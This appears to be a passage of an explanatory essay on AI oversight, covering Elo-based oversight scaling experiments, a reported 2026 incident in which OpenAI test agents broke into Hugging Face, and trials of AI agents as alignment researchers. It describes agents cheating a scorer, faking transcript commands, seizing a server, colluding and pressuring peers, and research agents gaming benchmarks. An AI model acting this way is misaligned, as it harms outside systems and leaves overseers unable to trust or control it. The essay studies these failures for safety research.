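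These experiments compare a few pairs of models at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader, the AI that tries to get round it, and use Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess. If the overseer's score is G and the evader's is H, the overseer wins with probability

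1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or 9.1%.

Each model gets two scores for every game, one as overseer and one as evader, based on its results against the other models. It also has a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Engels and colleagues assume that a game score depends on the general score g in a piecewise-linear way:

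- below some level g₁, the game score stays at a minimum, E₁;
- between g₁ and a higher level g₂, it is E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α is the slope;
- above g₂, it stays at a maximum.

Greater ability may improve a player's results in a game only within a certain range. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly brighter toddler. A superintelligence can't beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because both play perfectly. The researchers first checked this pattern on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Models below a certain level of ability played badly. Above that level, scores rose with ability until models found the strategy, then levelled off.

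The top of the curve matters for the equal-aligner thesis because, if a task has a ceiling that the overseer can reach, the evader gains nothing from further intelligence. A superintelligence would then be no harder to oversee than a competent system. Nobody knows whether detecting misalignment has such a ceiling.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to four games. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against an AI 400 points above it in general ability, allowing for intermediate overseers where these helped:

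| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the member who is secretly working against it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest of the games, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games. A more useful finding is that better debaters did not score higher as evaders, while better judges did score higher as overseers. This makes sense because a skilled debater arguing for the wrong answer faces an equally skilled opponent arguing for the right one.

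In Mafia and wargames too, general ability raised the overseer's score more than the evader's. In backdoor code, however, it helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it. The more capable models there were better at producing a fault that worked, but not at disguising it. When their fault worked, the overseer caught them as often as it caught the others.

The 400-point figures should be treated with caution because they come from extending straight lines beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. In backdoor code, the strongest evaders tested did not do significantly better than 50% even against the weakest overseers, far from the overseer's estimated 10%. Chatbot Arena votes are also an imperfect measure of intelligence because they partly reflect which style of answer people like.

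### Chains of overseers

An overseer 400 points below an AI doesn't have to oversee it directly. It could oversee one 200 points above itself, and that AI, once people trusted it, could oversee the final one. This is close to the succession of aligners that MacAskill hopes for, and Engels and colleagues call it nested scalable oversight. They work out the chance that every step in such a chain succeeds. If each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game scores, so that both slopes are 1, the chance with n equal steps is

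P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

Here g is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, and d is the final AI's score as an evader in the game minus the first overseer's score as an overseer. Each of the n steps has to cover g/n points of general ability. The remaining term, d − g, is the advantage that the game gives an evader over an overseer of equal general ability, and it is negative if the game favours the overseer.

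With a general gap of 400 points, a game that favours neither side has d = 400. One that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage has d = 0. The formula then gives:

| Steps | No advantage: each step | No advantage: whole chain | Overseer favoured: each step | Overseer favoured: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |

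Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, but it doesn't change which side the game favours. In a neutral game, an overseer wins only half the time against an AI no more capable than itself. Each step therefore succeeds at most half the time, however small the gap, and adding steps lowers the chance that all of them succeed. In the game that favours the overseer, very small steps would succeed 91% of the time, so shortening the steps can help. Two steps at 76% each are better than one at 50%, but a third raises each step's chance only to 82%, which doesn't make up for the additional chance of failure.

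At a gap of 400 points, two steps of oversight work better than one only if an overseer would defeat an equally capable AI at least 73% of the time. At 60%, people would have a better chance overseeing the final AI directly, though that chance would still be poor.

The formula treats the steps as independent, which they might not be. It also counts a step as a success when the overseer wins the game, and assumes that the AI it oversaw can then become the next overseer. In a real chain, an overseer that caught an AI hiding a fault in a program would have succeeded, but somebody would have to correct that AI and confirm the correction before letting it check the next one.

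### Equality is not a threshold

These experiments don't show the threshold at equal ability that one would expect if only an equal could oversee a model. In the Elo model, success declines smoothly as the gap in ability widens, and the task determines where the decline starts. An overseer of equal ability wins 50% of the time in a neutral game, 91% in a game that favours the overseer by 400 points, and 9% in one that favours the evader by 400 points. An overseer 400 points weaker than the evader still wins half the time in the game that favours the overseer.

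This counts against the strong equal-aligner thesis, at least for noticing a fault and confirming a repair. It fits the weaker view that an overseer can cope with a capability gap up to some limit, which differs by task. But the success rates are too low to be reassuring. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators expect aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. To win 999 games in 1,000, an overseer would have to score about 1,200 points above the evader. An equally capable overseer could have that lead only in a game that favoured it very heavily, so changing the task would often help more than replacing a weak overseer with an equal.

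These experiments differ from overseeing a misaligned superintelligence in ways that could make their results too optimistic. Most of the strong models argued for falsehoods only because a prompt told them to, and developers had trained many of them to be honest. An AI with its own reasons to deceive might be better at it. The two sides of a debate might also cooperate against the judge, which the experiments assume they won't. Most of the tasks have answers that researchers can look up or compute. Mafia comes closest to testing whether an overseer can detect hidden aims, but the researchers assigned those aims and knew who had them.

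Some of the differences might work the other way. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI judges do badly at debates partly because they are mostly trained to answer questions directly, so training them to judge might help. The 2026 training study points out that developers could use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a small Gemini model judging a larger one would be a fairly close stand-in for the real overseer. However, models from the same family may share blind spots, and a judge can't penalise a mistake it would make itself.

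## How misbehaviour in deployed models was found and corrected

In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. People had to work out from records what had happened and why, without the answer key that researchers usually have when they test weak overseers.

Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, made up about 95% of the agents involved. Both ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, because the test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

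In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible by mistake. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents got in touch through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

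The agents were trying to cheat. They worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents did all this for no gain in score.

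### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's significance |
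| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a server that agents used | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test, and the next day connected it to Hugging Face |

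Noticing the misbehaviour didn't take great intelligence. One sign was a crash, and the staff who investigated on 27 June already knew that the agents were using a message board. They didn't grasp how serious this was, and nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. A more intelligent overseer might have drawn the right conclusion in June, but the same staff might also have done so if they had had a stricter rule. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

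Hugging Face was quicker, cutting the agents off on 13 July, two days after they got in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts helped to flag the break-in. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It used GLM-5.2 instead, which anyone can download and run.

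GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than the attackers, but it could still trace what they had done. Hugging Face had records that didn't come from the attackers, though these didn't show whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and had also come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation. By comparing their findings, the two companies established that the agents were OpenAI's.

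OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their cheating. But OpenAI made this claim after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so it is little evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind. The monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is already harder to monitor.

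OpenAI went back over millions of records from training and testing and found ways of cheating during training that it hadn't known about. Any list of known incidents therefore leaves out an unknown amount of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. The July agents were also easier to catch than a misaligned superintelligence would be. They left obvious traces, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer.

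### Equals on the message board

The incident also gives some idea of how AI agents behave when they see misconduct by their equals, because thousands of agents of about the same ability were running at once. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were inclined to help their peers.

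Some agents refused, and a few took destructive action to stop other agents from transferring private data. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says this happened because its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

Nobody had appointed these agents as overseers, and an AI trained for that job might behave differently. But most of them understood what the others were doing and still didn't stop it, even though that understanding is the advantage an equally capable overseer is supposed to have.

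### An investigation that relied on one of the models involved

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or parts of words long. No human could read all that in the time, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They estimate that the agents used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

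Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, was therefore the main analyst of the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that Sol often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound *too* worrying. One reason it gave was that the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

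The analysts also made plain mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The researchers checked what they could without relying on Sol's account. To find out whether transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also tested their method for working out when events happened against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.

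Other findings were harder to check. Some agents had learned to make their transcript show one command while they ran another. Sol searched for this and found it in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed at least one fake that the researchers knew about, made by the agent that had started the main message board. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. A more skilful one might have escaped both Sol and the researchers.

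OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could see and publish. It first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later supplied a much fuller set. The investigators couldn't question the research prototype. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording.

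Their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation should cover these questions and could take weeks or months. Outsiders could therefore confirm much of what the agents did and wrote, but they have only OpenAI's account of what caused the behaviour and whether the remedies work.

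### Where OpenAI located the cause

OpenAI examined the model's training and the test and found several contributing causes, one of which was that training had rewarded cheating. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got access to it, copied it, and received a high reward. In a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased sharply.

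The test's setup made the misbehaviour worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' models can, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board.

This explanation is believable and people could act on it, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Cheating may have risen during training because training rewarded it, or partly because the model was becoming more able to cheat. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the rewarded cheating and one without, and comparing them on impossible tasks. Neither of its August accounts describes such an experiment or reports finding the tendency in the prototype's weights. OpenAI found what had probably taught the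 model to cheat, which is useful for the next model but doesn't remove the tendency from this one.

OpenAI also found that it could greatly reduce the behaviour without changing the models' weights. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The setting also made a big difference for the models that cheated less widely after being told that cheating was acceptable.

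Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents are running. If the same reduction applied to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would remain. In July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

### Withdrawal and retraining

OpenAI retired the prototype instead of trying to repair it. By 23 July it had shut down all known work involving that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all further training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version. OpenAI (2026) says that it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. Sol, which had played a smaller part, remained in public use with its normal safeguards.

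Humans can withdraw a model without understanding its aims, so in this case they could respond to a dangerous system without help from an equally capable AI. Withdrawal works only while people control every copy, and OpenAI did not find one version until 29 July. It also does not undo what the system has already done to its surroundings. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that the earlier attackers had left on OpenAI's server to take control of the server again.

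More broadly, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company reported on 26 August. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward the agent for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. New training exercises are meant to teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions, even when they come across a stranger's password.

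This correction addresses the likely cause, because the old rewards encouraged models to complete tasks by any available means. But it could fail as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, if models learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that graders notice.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, gave some early evidence. It belongs to the same generation of work as the prototype but isn't a repaired version of it. OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment at every stage, from the choice of training text to the grading, and reports that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Transformer points out that Astra is also remarkably good at detecting when it is being tested, so its good behaviour may be a response to the testing.

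## Trials of AI systems as alignment researchers

After the Hugging Face break-in, AI did much of the reading, but people decided what to correct and how. A more ambitious idea is to have an AI agent, called an automated alignment researcher, propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments. OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) assumes, much like step 4, that humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. But it proposed building only a "roughly human-level" AI alignment researcher, far less capable than the superintelligence it would eventually help to align. OpenAI planned to align this researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To check the researcher's own alignment, OpenAI planned to automate the search for problems in its behaviour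 and internals, and to test the whole procedure on models it had deliberately misaligned. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). This history is evidence about one company's priorities, but hardly any evidence about whether the plan could work. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the researchers leaving OpenAI,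 went on to co-author a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The trial used the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, which the Superalignment team had posed in 2023. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. Their task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. The measure was again the performance gap recovered, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

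Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents came up with their own ideas, tested them and shared the results on a forum. One agent used the fact that a sound judgement shouldn't depend on the order of the two answers. If a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, it should still give A 70% when A comes second. The agent adjusted the student's weights to make its judgements confident and consistent across orderings, which doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Together with the teacher's labels, this recovered 93% of the gap.

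People still had to give the agents some direction. When the researchers didn't assign each agent a different, loosely described starting point, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even then, they recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

The agents also tried to game the score. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a score back, so they could check an answer by changing only that prediction and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure of. They also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.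 Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. But agents that didn't cheat could still check their ideas against the test set hundreds of times, so the score of 0.97 probably overstates the best method's performance. Results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, which was still double what the best human-tuned method achieved. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

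The gains did not carry over when the researchers tried one of the methods on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production", which may be too strong. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the 97% method may never have been tested in production. The researchers also tried only one simple way of getting the model to express its preferences. Still, the trial gives no evidence that the agents' discoveries work on a large commercial model.

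### Ten failures with a score

An earlier paper, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), came closer to testing the correction of bad conduct than the recovery of a performance gap does. Its agent starts from a single example of a known failure, works out what kinds of question trigger the failure, and writes many more of them along with harmless counterparts. It then trains the model on good answers. On an outside test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this reduced a small model's failure rate from 68% to 42%.

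In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a much larger trial. It covered ten failures:

- sycophancy;
- deception under pressure;
- power seeking;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal;
- claims that a source doesn't support;
- hiding uncertainty;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request succeeds;
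- obeying instructions planted in a document that the model is processing.

The models to be corrected were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers chose ones that had plenty of room to improve.

For each failure, AI "librarians" first surveyed the published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The rules barred agents from training the small model on answers written by Claude or any other stronger model. Nearly three-quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own answers.

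The score depended on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the method had covered:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. Suppose a method had these effects:

| Benchmark | Original score | New score | Gap closed |
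|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% |

The ordinary average is 37%, and the geometric mean is 29%. If the third benchmark hadn't improved at all, the ordinary average would be 33% and the geometric mean zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one version of a failure and neglecting the others.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which tested the same kind of failure in a new form. Agents working on planted instructions, for example, had trained on text-based attacks, while the unseen test involved a model using software tools. In Petri audits, the models trained with the chosen methods had better average scores than the untrained ones for almost every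 failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

After the fixes, the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, according to the paper's appendix. Anthropic's summary of the study nevertheless says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. Each drop was small enough to pass the study's statistical check, which would miss anything below about 11 to 13 points. But drops in all ten cases are hard to attribute to chance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

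### One human attempt against 150

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each published on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison is uneven because the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, each informed by earlier results. One human proposal for reducing deception described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which may show how easily an untested proposal goes wrong.

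Press reports overstated Claude's lead over human researchers. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that Claude closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for a conventional human effort. But the 20% is the average for six researchers' proposals, and Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best of those. The two methods also shared a central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

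The agents seem to have been better at selecting and refining known ideas than at inventing new ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Selecting and refining may have been enough for the job. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents develop them, the results were about as good as in 30 runs without human ideas.

A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%), and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed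 some cheating.

### A weaker aligner for a stronger model

In most of the August study, the aligner was far more capable than the model it corrected, which is the reverse of the situation that worries people. In one test, however, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and the early Opus scores 158. The early version had received some initial training with material relevant to alignment, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its products.

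Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once. The researchers scored each attempt with Petri audits and rejected any that made one of the ten significantly worse, made the trained model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested. They kept the training method fixed, so Sonnet 5 could choose only the training examples.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet's version was therefore about a quarter further from a perfect score, with 35% of the gap remaining instead of 28%. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

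That figure compares two different jobs, since Anthropic's procedure has to prepare a product for everything its users might do, while Sonnet 5 worked only on the ten failures in the audit. Sonnet 5's result was also the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit that supplied the score. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That omission matters because reinforcement learning seems to have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat before the attack on Hugging Face.

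Even so, the test is direct evidence against the strong equal-aligner thesis. An aligner slightly weaker than its subject improved the subject's behaviour, and the audits confirmed the improvement. Sonnet 5 wrote examples, looked at the score and tried again, without having to find the failures in Opus's weights or follow Opus's reasoning. Developers do much the same when they retrain a model without knowing where a fault lies.

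The result is much weaker evidence about large capability gaps. The aligner and its subject were only two points apart on the index, so the result is consistent with the view that an aligner must be *almost* equal to its subject. The winning examples were simple, which suggests that a considerably weaker model or a patient person might have found something similar. Repeating the test with a series of weaker aligners would show how quickly the results get worse as the gap grows.

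The early Opus also misbehaved when the auditor gave it the opportunity, so Sonnet 5 had something to correct. This distinguished it from a misaligned superintelligence more importantly than ability did. A system that behaved perfectly in every audit would start with a perfect score, which no set of examples could improve, and an automated researcher would have no more evidence to work from than a human one.

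### Choosing what to measure

The word "well-characterized" in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper is an important restriction. A version posted on Anthropic's blog in August had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The trials show that AI agents can search very effectively for a fix once somebody has described the failure and built a way to score it. Other researchers have found the same outside alignment. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning a raw language model into one that matched its developer's finished version on six tasks. The paper suggests that anyone who can automatically score the behaviour they want could do the same.

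In the August study, people set up the scoring. They chose the ten failures and checked about 25 questions and 25 answers from every candidate benchmark by hand to make sure it measured what it was supposed to. Their choices had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for planted instructions, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third.

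In another example, agents spent week-long runs trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 out of 100, partly by refusing harmless requests. The best attempt that didn't do this scored 22. The researchers had foreseen the problem and told the system to reject such attempts. Without that rule, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring but less helpful model.

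Beyond a certain point, higher scores also stopped indicating a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the deception leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for deception on Petri, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The difference is within the margin of error, so the audit detected no gain from the searching between the middle and the top of the leaderboard.

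Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 454* that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions, because that would remove the only meaningful role humans had played in the April trial. But humans also chose the problem, built the tests and caught the cheating in that trial. The August result suggests that agents can already work without human research directions when the goal is fixed, but not that they can set the goal.

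The evidence on that is thinner and less favourable to the agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and research agents create benchmarks together. It found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents weren't good enough at finding cheating in research work. Clubic describes an August study, co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in which agents attempting open-ended research gave up promising lines of inquiry too early and neglected outside feedback. That study covered only two agent-written papers, and Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that its design was partly subjective.

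Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first limit of their approach, since the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict failures in the next generation of AI from those in earlier generations. They also suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. A3 already does a simple version of this from one example, which an auditor or user has to supply. Some failures may also appear only over days of independent work, so each attempted fix would take days to judge instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

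## Whether an AI aligner could itself be trusted

If AI agents could also set the goals and judge whether they had met them, people would have little left to do except decide whether to believe the results. Several published plans for building superintelligence safely rely on such agents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical plan. It starts with Agent 0, which humans can still check. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align Agent 1, which is slightly more capable, and to gather evidence about whether it is safe. If the evidence is good enough, developers put Agent 1 to work on Agent 2, and so on up to a superintelligence, with people delegating more of the research each time.

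Each round of research ends with a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). The assessment of Agent 1 must also cover whether people will be able to judge its research, because that research will be the evidence about Agent 2. An aligner is still a black box under this plan, as in step 5 of the argument, but the plan is meant to give people good reason to trust each aligner before they rely on it.

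### Carlsmith's case for the plan

In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that developers should first aim for an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. People who couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves might still be able to build this AI and then align one with its help.

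In posing their dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that help from human-level AI would be enough. Carlsmith accepts that they may be right. If they are, he thinks people should either not build superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating their brains on computers. If human-level AI could be enough, success depends on whether people can judge the AI's research, deal with scheming and invest enough time and money.

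How well people can judge research depends on its type. Some alignment research aims to raise a score, such as the performance gap recovered. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where people argue about what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds. He worries more about conceptual research, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and their record in comparable fields such as philosophy and futurism is weak. Working out how an AI might become dangerous is one example of such research. He would automate experimental work first, then use it to test and improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

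People can judge research by examining the work itself or whoever produced it. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. She has much less evidence of this kind about an AI, so she has to examine its work more closely.

Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do alignment research may not be schemers. If they are, developers might detect the scheming or train it away. They could also use scheming AIs as a temporary measure, though he considers this very dangerous. They would give the AIs only work that people can check even if the AIs try to sabotage it, and would block the AIs' other ways of doing harm.

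Carlsmith offers no special solution to the problem of resources. Alignment is a young field with few examples to train on, and companies would have to provide engineers, computing power and, above all, time. They can easily fall short, as OpenAI did when it reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the share of computing power it had promised. Carlsmith concludes that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure on any of these fronts is worryingly plausible.

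He also points out that a safety assessment is partly conceptual work even for the first AI researcher, because somebody has to combine many experiments into one accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that humans can do this without much AI help. The paper by Bowkis and colleagues is mainly about how making this estimate could go wrong.

### A convincing assessment that is false

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the possibility that people wrongly believe they have aligned the next agent. They assume that none of the agents is scheming, and they set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows it.

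Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely test a very capable AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with planted faults, and probes of activations. Somebody then has to judge how to combine the results and how much they reveal about the AI's real aims. Bowkis and colleagues call these jobs "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear standard of success and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An agent that learns from human approval will learn the same misjudgements.

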